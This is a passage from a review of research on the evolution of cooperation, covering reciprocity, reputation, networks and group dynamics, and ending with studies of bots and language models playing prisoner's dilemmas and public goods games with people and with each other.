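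Assortment can also help after cooperation has become common. Cooperation among reciprocators tends to collapse eventually, because unconditional cooperators spread by chance and defectors then exploit them. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen and colleagues, 2012) found that repetition with only a small amount of assortment leads to high levels of cooperation, maintained by conditional strategies. One reason may be that, at w = 0.9, permanent defectors can't keep out tit-for-tat players once r is above 4.8% (see the previous table), so cooperation can recover after each collapse. Competition between groups played a similar role in Efferson and colleagues' simulations.

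### Reciprocity between neighbours

A network creates assortment among reciprocators, but its effect again depends on how behaviour spreads. The next table shows results for tit-for-tat players with b = 3 and c = 1, calculated from the standard formulas for weak selection in large populations. On the networks, each player has four neighbours and plays a separate repeated game with each.

| Population | w needed to resist defectors | w needed to spread among defectors |
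|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 0.33 | impossible |
| Network, death-birth updating | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Network, birth-death updating | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Under death-birth updating, neighbours compete to fill an empty place. Unconditional cooperators would fail on this network because b/c is below the number of neighbours, k = 4. Tit-for-tat players can spread on it even if pairs play only 1.4 rounds on average, though such short games would not be enough without the network.

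Under birth-death updating, where fitter individuals reproduce and their offspring replace random neighbours, the network makes it easier for reciprocity to start but harder for it to resist defectors. With w = 0.35, tit-for-tat players could resist defectors in a well-mixed population but not on the network. A tit-for-tat player who helps a defecting neighbour in the first round helps a direct competitor. *Direct reciprocity on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) found that networks make the stability condition stricter both under this rule and when players compare themselves with one neighbour.

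Simulations also suggest that combining direct reciprocity with spatial structure can strongly promote cooperation. In *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity* (Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues, 2013), players in spatial populations used strategies based on the previous round, and cooperation prevailed even in severe prisoner's dilemmas.

### Personal experience or reputation

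Repetition and reputation don't complement each other in this way, because both mainly remove the temptation. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) builds on a framework by Schmid and colleagues in which the two can be compared directly. Random pairs from a population play the donation game, and after each game another may follow. Each player privately considers every other player good or bad and helps only those she considers good. Some players judge a person only by how that person treated them, while others also count how they see that person treat third parties. These observations are sometimes wrong.

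With b = 3 and c = 1, players who rely on their own experience can sustain cooperation only if the chance that a pair meets again is above the usual threshold of one third. In a population of 50, players who count everything they see need a chance of only about 0.01 if they never misread an act, and 0.014 if they misread 10% of other people's games. The chance can be this low because a refusal to cooperate affects how everyone treats the player who refused. But if players misread more than a third of other people's games, cooperation is easier to sustain when they rely on their own experience.

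To test whether cooperation evolves, Schmid and colleagues simulated 50 players, with a benefit five times the cost and new strategies appearing rarely. The table shows how much of the time the population spent close to conditional cooperation. It spent nearly all the rest close to permanent defection.

| Chance that a pair meets again | Players use only their own experience | Players also use what they observe |
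|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 64% |
| 1 (endless games) | 94% | 75% |

Reputation worked much better than personal experience in short games because it exposes defectors before they have exploited many people. In endless games this early warning gives no advantage, and personal experience did better even when observers made no mistakes. A few players who rely on reputation have trouble spreading among defectors because, like image scorers, they lose their good reputation with each other when they refuse to help defectors. Players who rely on their own experience avoid this problem.

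This weakness also makes reputation more sensitive to experimentation. Reputation works best when nearly everyone uses it, so cooperation based on it fell sharply when players often tried random strategies. Direct reciprocity was largely unaffected.

When players could choose between reputation and their own experience, they mostly used reputation if observations were reliable and pairs met a moderate number of times. If observations were noisy, they relied on their own experience when pairs met often and defected when pairs met only a few times. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* adds a practical reason to use reputation in larger populations, where people can't remember how every partner has treated them.

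Schmid and colleagues also considered players who always use their own experience and sometimes use what they observe. This mixed approach didn't extend the range of conditions under which cooperation can be an equilibrium, because whenever it could sustain cooperation, either personal experience alone or full use of all observations could too.

### Helping forward

People sometimes help a stranger because somebody else has just helped them. Researchers call this upstream, generalized or pay-it-forward reciprocity. The 2024 extension of Schmid and colleagues' framework lets it compete with direct and indirect reciprocity.

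Paying help forward can't sustain cooperation on its own, because a grateful player helps whoever comes next, and defectors receive as much of this help as anyone else without passing it on. In large experiments where people could pass gifts along a chain, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016) found that the resulting cooperation didn't last (*Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*).

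Reputation can make up for this weakness. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, modelled a population of defectors, discriminators who help anyone with a good reputation, and players who pass help on to others. Discriminators help many of the players who pass help on, but they don't help known defectors.

In one example, the benefit is ten times the cost. Players who help forward are grateful 70% of the time, and 80% of them have a good reputation. The population settles at about 9% discriminators, 30% players who help forward and 62% defectors. Players who help forward then get extra help from discriminators in 7% of their meetings, which is worth 0.7 times the cost of helping once. This equals what they give up by helping 70% of the time.

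These equations fix the chance that a player is grateful at 70%, which is unrealistic in this mixture because players receive help in only about 28% of meetings. Dubey and Chakraborty therefore also ran simulations on networks, where each player's gratitude and reputation depended on what had actually happened.

In the simulations, the outcome depended on whether everyone got a fresh start in each generation or only newcomers did. Under some rules the three types coexisted, and under others discriminators took over. Reputation could therefore support or displace helping forward, although its effect on cooperation was mostly positive. Helping forward was most common at an intermediate number of neighbours, because extra neighbours expose helpers to more defectors and make clustering harder.

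### Reputation in groups of three

*Edge-based reputation promotes cooperation in simplicial complexes* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2025) combines reputation with higher-order interactions. In its model, 500 players interact in pairs and in groups of three. In a group of three, the payoffs between two players depend on whether the third treats them alike. Each player rates her neighbours by her own experience, by the ratings of neighbours they have in common, or by a mixture.

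Players use these ratings only to decide whom to imitate. Each player looks at the neighbour she rates highest, and is more likely to copy that neighbour's behaviour if it has earned more. A bad reputation therefore makes a player less likely to be imitated, but doesn't reduce the help she receives.

Cooperation was generally higher than in an earlier version of the model that lacked reputation, and personal experience worked better than the ratings of common neighbours. Du and colleagues suggest that second-hand ratings respond too slowly when behaviour changes.

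They also found that more three-player interactions raised cooperation when the temptation to defect in them was low and reduced it when it was high. They attribute the reduction to bad reputations spreading faster, but the payoffs alone may explain it. In their main setting, defecting against a cooperator yields 1.2 in a pair. In a group of three whose third member treats the other two alike, it can yield 1.5, and cooperating with a defector also loses more. Replacing pairs with such groups makes the average dilemma harsher, so cooperation might fall even without reputations. Using the same payoffs in pairs and groups would separate the two explanations.

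### When mechanisms interfere

Having several relationships can weaken reciprocity in each of them. Suppose Ben defects against Ann, and Ann, still annoyed, defects against Carla. Carla, who did nothing to provoke this, may then retaliate. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) found that such spillovers make cooperation harder to sustain, especially when players have many connections, and that players must be more forgiving to sustain it.

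Reputation can also undermine itself when people belong to smaller groups within a larger one. In *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024), each player can contribute to a project that benefits everyone or to one that benefits only their local group, or keep their money. Players then meet someone from their local group and can help that person at a cost to themselves. They know how others behaved before and can refuse to help those who didn't contribute.

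Reputation can protect contributions to a global or local project against defectors when only one of the projects exists, but when both exist, the local project can displace the global one. In one example, 25 people live in five local groups of five. A contribution costs 1 and produces 3 for the global project or 2 for a local one, shared equally among the people it benefits.

| What people do | Net earnings per person from the projects |
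|---|---|
| Everyone contributes globally | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| One local group switches to its own project | 2 + 2.4 − 1 = 3.4 for its members |
| Every group switches to its own project | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The first group to switch gains because each member still receives 2.4 from the other 20 people's contributions to the global project. Its members also keep their reputations with each other, so they continue to help one another. If every group switches, everyone ends up with half of what they started with.

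A local group gains by switching together from the global project to its own unless the global project produces more than all the local projects combined. With five groups, a global contribution would have to produce more than 10 to prevent this, compared with 2 for a local one. Schnell and Muthukrishna compare this to corruption and nepotism, where people cooperate with family and friends at the expense of society.

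One person can't start the switch alone in this example, because the others in her group would stop helping her. By Schnell and Muthukrishna's formula, at least three of the five members must switch at the same time, so a small clique could still threaten the global project.

*Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation* (Gross, Méder et al., 2024) criticizes this model because its players exchange help only within their local group. If people often meet outsiders, they have a reason to care what outsiders think of them. In an experiment with frequent meetings between groups, participants helped outsiders as readily as they helped members of their own group. Outsiders also rewarded people who contributed to the global project more than those who contributed only to their own group's project.

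In *Reply to Gross et al*, Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) agree that global cooperation would be more stable if people interacted with outsiders more often than with their own group. They doubt that this is realistic, since people mostly live, work and socialize within local communities. The experiment shows that, given enough contact, people will use reputation to reward cooperation beyond their own group. But the researchers set how often participants met outsiders, so the experiment can't settle whether that much contact is realistic.

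## Artificial agents under the same conditions

Some players in a population may be computer programs. A program can follow a fixed rule, learn from its payoffs or, like the language models behind chatbots, choose after reading a description of the game. How a program chooses determines whether the conditions for cooperation apply to it.

### Why models of bots often assume one-shot, anonymous play

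Si, He and colleagues (2024) note in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* that models of mixed populations usually have people and bots meet once and anonymously, which makes the bots easy to specify. A bot in a one-shot game needs only a fixed action, such as cooperating every time. In a repeated game it would need a rule for responding to its partner's earlier moves, and in a game with reputations it would also need a way of judging people. If anonymity keeps people from telling who is a bot, modelers can also ignore any reluctance to cooperate with machines.

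### When people copy cooperative bots

Si and colleagues simulated a well-mixed population of 500, in which up to half the players were bots. The bots never changed, while the human players imitated others by the common rule with an intensity parameter. In one set of simulations, which used a donation game with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, bots raised cooperation among the human players when the intensity was below about 100. Above that, the human players defected with or without bots.

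In a very large population, bots that always cooperate help cooperators and defectors equally often, so defectors still earn c more per game than cooperators. The bots make a difference only because people sometimes copy them.

Let ρ be the share of bots, x the share of human players who cooperate, and β the intensity. If players compare average earnings per game, a cooperator who looks at a defector is e^(βc) times as likely to switch as a defector who looks at a cooperator. But defectors can copy bots as well as human cooperators. Switches in the two directions balance when

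ρ + (1 − ρ)x = (1 − ρ)x × e^(βc)

which gives

x = ρ / [(1 − ρ)(e^(βc) − 1)]

If this is above 1, all the human players end up cooperating. The table uses c = 1. The benefit b makes no difference.

| Intensity (β) | Human cooperation with 10% bots | Human cooperation with 50% bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 100% |
| 1 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.0005% | 0.005% |

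With c = 0.1, the last row corresponds to an intensity of 100, about where Si and colleagues' bots stopped having an effect.

### How bots can break up clusters

Bots can reduce human cooperation when players have fixed neighbours. Si and colleagues also simulated 100,000 players on a grid, each with eight neighbours, at an intensity of 10. Without bots, clusters of cooperators survived if b/c was above about 8.7. Above that threshold, adding cooperative bots lowered human cooperation. Below it, bots helped slightly, but human cooperation stayed under 10% even when half the players were bots.

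Without bots, a cooperator at a straight border on this grid has five cooperating neighbours, and the defector beside her has three. With b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, the cooperator earns 4.7 and the defector 3.3. If bots that always cooperate replace a random half of all players, their average earnings become 6.35 and 6.05. The cooperator's lead is so small that a defector with one more bot nearby can overtake her. Defectors can also exploit the bots indefinitely, whereas human neighbours start to defect when they see defection paying off.

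In one version of the model, bots did raise cooperation on the grid. Each bot cooperated with 90% probability in every round, and the simulated people copied this probability instead of the bot's latest action. A bot that happened to defect could earn a lot, which led its neighbours to adopt its 90% rule. This is hard to apply to real people, who would see only that the bot had defected and done well.

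### People with an AI partner

People may behave differently when they know their partner is a machine. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews evidence of a "machine penalty". In one-shot games without communication, people expect an AI to cooperate as much as a person would, but they cooperate with it less and feel less guilty about exploiting it.

Anwar and Georgalos tested whether this also happens in repeated games where players can talk. Each of their 234 participants played seven prisoner's dilemmas with w = 0.8, or an average of five rounds each. Most played against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, and knew it.

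| Partner | Chat | Participants | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each game | 72 | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 83.2% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 69.0% |

Without chat, GPT-5.2 began at least 98% of games by cooperating, but participants did so in only 50% to 65%. By the confidence threshold formula, cooperating was the better choice for anyone who thought their partner was more than 27% likely to cooperate. Apparently, many participants weren't that confident until one conversation reassured them. That conversation raised participants' cooperation from 49% to 84% of rounds. More conversation added almost nothing, probably because GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so there was little to renegotiate.

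The experiment had no treatment in which two people played without chat, so it can't show whether the machine penalty exists in silent repeated games. But participants' opening cooperation was close to the 61% that Dal Bó and Fréchette found between people in a game with the same confidence threshold.

With chat before every round, participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. This difference is less certain because it was no longer significant in the last three games, the chat periods with GPT-5.2 were three times as long, and the two treatments took place at different universities. The silent treatment and the treatment with chat before each game also took place at different universities, though this is unlikely to explain a 36-point gap.

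### One machine in a group

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied 236 people in a public goods game. Each group had three people and one bot, which the researchers described as either a person or an AI. In each of ten rounds, players could contribute up to 100 tokens. For each token contributed, every member received 0.375 tokens. Participants learned only the group's total contribution.

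Average contributions began at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. People gave more after rounds in which they or the others had given more. The label made little difference, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 5 tokens.

The bot's behaviour made no significant difference either, although some bots gave all 100 tokens in every round and others gave nothing. Participants couldn't tell what the fourth player had contributed. The experiment therefore shows that an AI label alone didn't make people contribute less, but it doesn't show how they would respond to an AI they could see free-riding. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which people did cooperate less when they believed all their partners were machines.

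### Language models in one-shot and repeated games

Language models playing each other may not cooperate at all without some reason to expect something in return. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each told to maximize its own points, in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. In one-shot games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller Qwen model defected almost every time. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

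The next table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. In the repeated and reputation games, w was 0.8.

| Setting | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One-shot | 7% |
| Repeated with the same partner | 59% |
| New partners, with their recent actions known | 32% |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' actions also known | 23% |
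| One-shot, with binding contracts | 80% |

The models did slightly worse when they had information about earlier partners, even though it should let them recognize a justified refusal. People in Milinski's experiments also seemed to rely on simple scores.

Models respond to a partner's reputation, but far less than to how the partner actually plays. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds against scripted partners. They cooperated 62% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42% with those described as competitive. When grouped by the partner's strategy, they cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with an exploitative one.

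### Do models respond to the future?

Evidence is mixed on whether a higher continuation probability increases cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found no clear effect of raising w from 0.7 to 0.9 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But with b = 2 and c = 1, the confidence threshold is only 43% even at w = 0.7, so cooperating already had the higher expected payoff for a player who saw a 50% chance of a cooperative partner. Values of w below 0.5, where cooperation can't be an equilibrium, would be a stronger test. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) reports a repeated trust game in which cooperation was near its highest level at w = 0.925 but did not rise steadily with w. In *Coopshift* (2026), researchers told models either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. The 99% chance raised cooperation in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on the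 game and the model.

Some models take a known last round into account. Against generous partners in de Melo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 always defected in round 20, the last round, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a similar contrast in ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

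Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake. A simpler possibility is that Claude was following a rule like tit-for-tat without making an exception for the last round. It cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected, and some of its scripted partners never cooperated.

### Language models on networks

Early language models did not respond to fixed neighbours as people do. In 2024, Han and colleagues repeated the human ring experiment with models told to pretend to be human. With eight players, two neighbours each and b/c = 6, GPT-4 cooperated more when its partners kept changing than when they stayed the same, the reverse of what people did. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever b/c and k were.

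A more recent test found a closer match, at least on average. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) put language models on the same large networks that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had used with people. The table compares people with Meta's Llama 4.

| Network | Neighbours | People cooperated | Llama 4 cooperated |
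|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Fixed | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Grid | Changing | 29.2% | 23.8% |
| Uneven | Fixed | 40.5% | 31.4% |
| Uneven | Changing | 32.2% | 36.1% |

On the grid, both people and Llama 4 cooperated somewhat more with fixed neighbours, but on the uneven network only people did. The researchers chose Llama 4 from nine models because its results on the fixed grid came closest to people's, so some of the similarity is unsurprising. However, after defecting on the fixed grid, Llama 4 responded to cooperating neighbours in the opposite direction from people.

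The choice of model can affect cooperation more than the type of network does. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) tested older, smaller models on three types of changing network. Mistral cooperated at least 94% of the time on all three, while Phi-3 cooperated at most 37% of the time.

### When the thresholds apply to AI agents

A condition like w > c/b shows when one strategy earns more than another, but it predicts what agents will do only if earnings influence their behaviour. A language model's choices may instead reflect its training or instructions. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) asked models to write strategies with different attitudes. With the same payoffs, Claude 4.6's aggressive strategies never cooperated with each other, while its cooperative ones did so 99% of the time.

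Cooperation can also change when a company releases a new model. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Neither change means that the payoffs in these games selected for a different strategy.

Payoffs would matter if users switched to whichever model earned the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with the replicator equation, starting with equal shares of the six models. The share of the possible gain that the models achieved fell from 7% to 2% in one-shot games and rose from 59% to 99% in repeated games. Selection therefore favoured defection in one-shot games and cooperation in repeated ones, as expected from the theory. But no new models entered during the simulation to undermine cooperation, so the results don't show that cooperation would last.

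Training on payoffs can have a similar effect. Anwar and Georgalos describe research by Kasberger and colleagues on Q-learning programs, which learn from the rewards their actions bring. Like people, these programs cooperated more when w or the reward for mutual cooperation was higher, but they cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky. Two GPT-3.5 agents playing the same game hardly responded to changes in either.

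A model that hasn't learned from the game's payoffs may still reason about them. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first when the game could always continue, but defected in a known last round. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), however, a Gemini model reasoned incorrectly about a game that had a 75% chance of ending after each round. It calculated an average length of four rounds instead of 1.33, and argued for tit-for-tat. With the payoffs it listed, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if w, the chance of another round, is at least 0.5, but w was 0.25.

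The network condition b/c > k is harder to apply to AI agents because it assumes that agents copy successful neighbours. An agent that reasons about its own future earnings has no reason to behave as the condition predicts. The condition could become relevant if, for example, companies used AI agents to trade with a few regular partners and replaced their own agents with copies of whichever partner's agent had earned the most. Even then, if each company compared its agent with only one partner's agent at a time, weak selection would not favour unconditional cooperation, however large b/c was.
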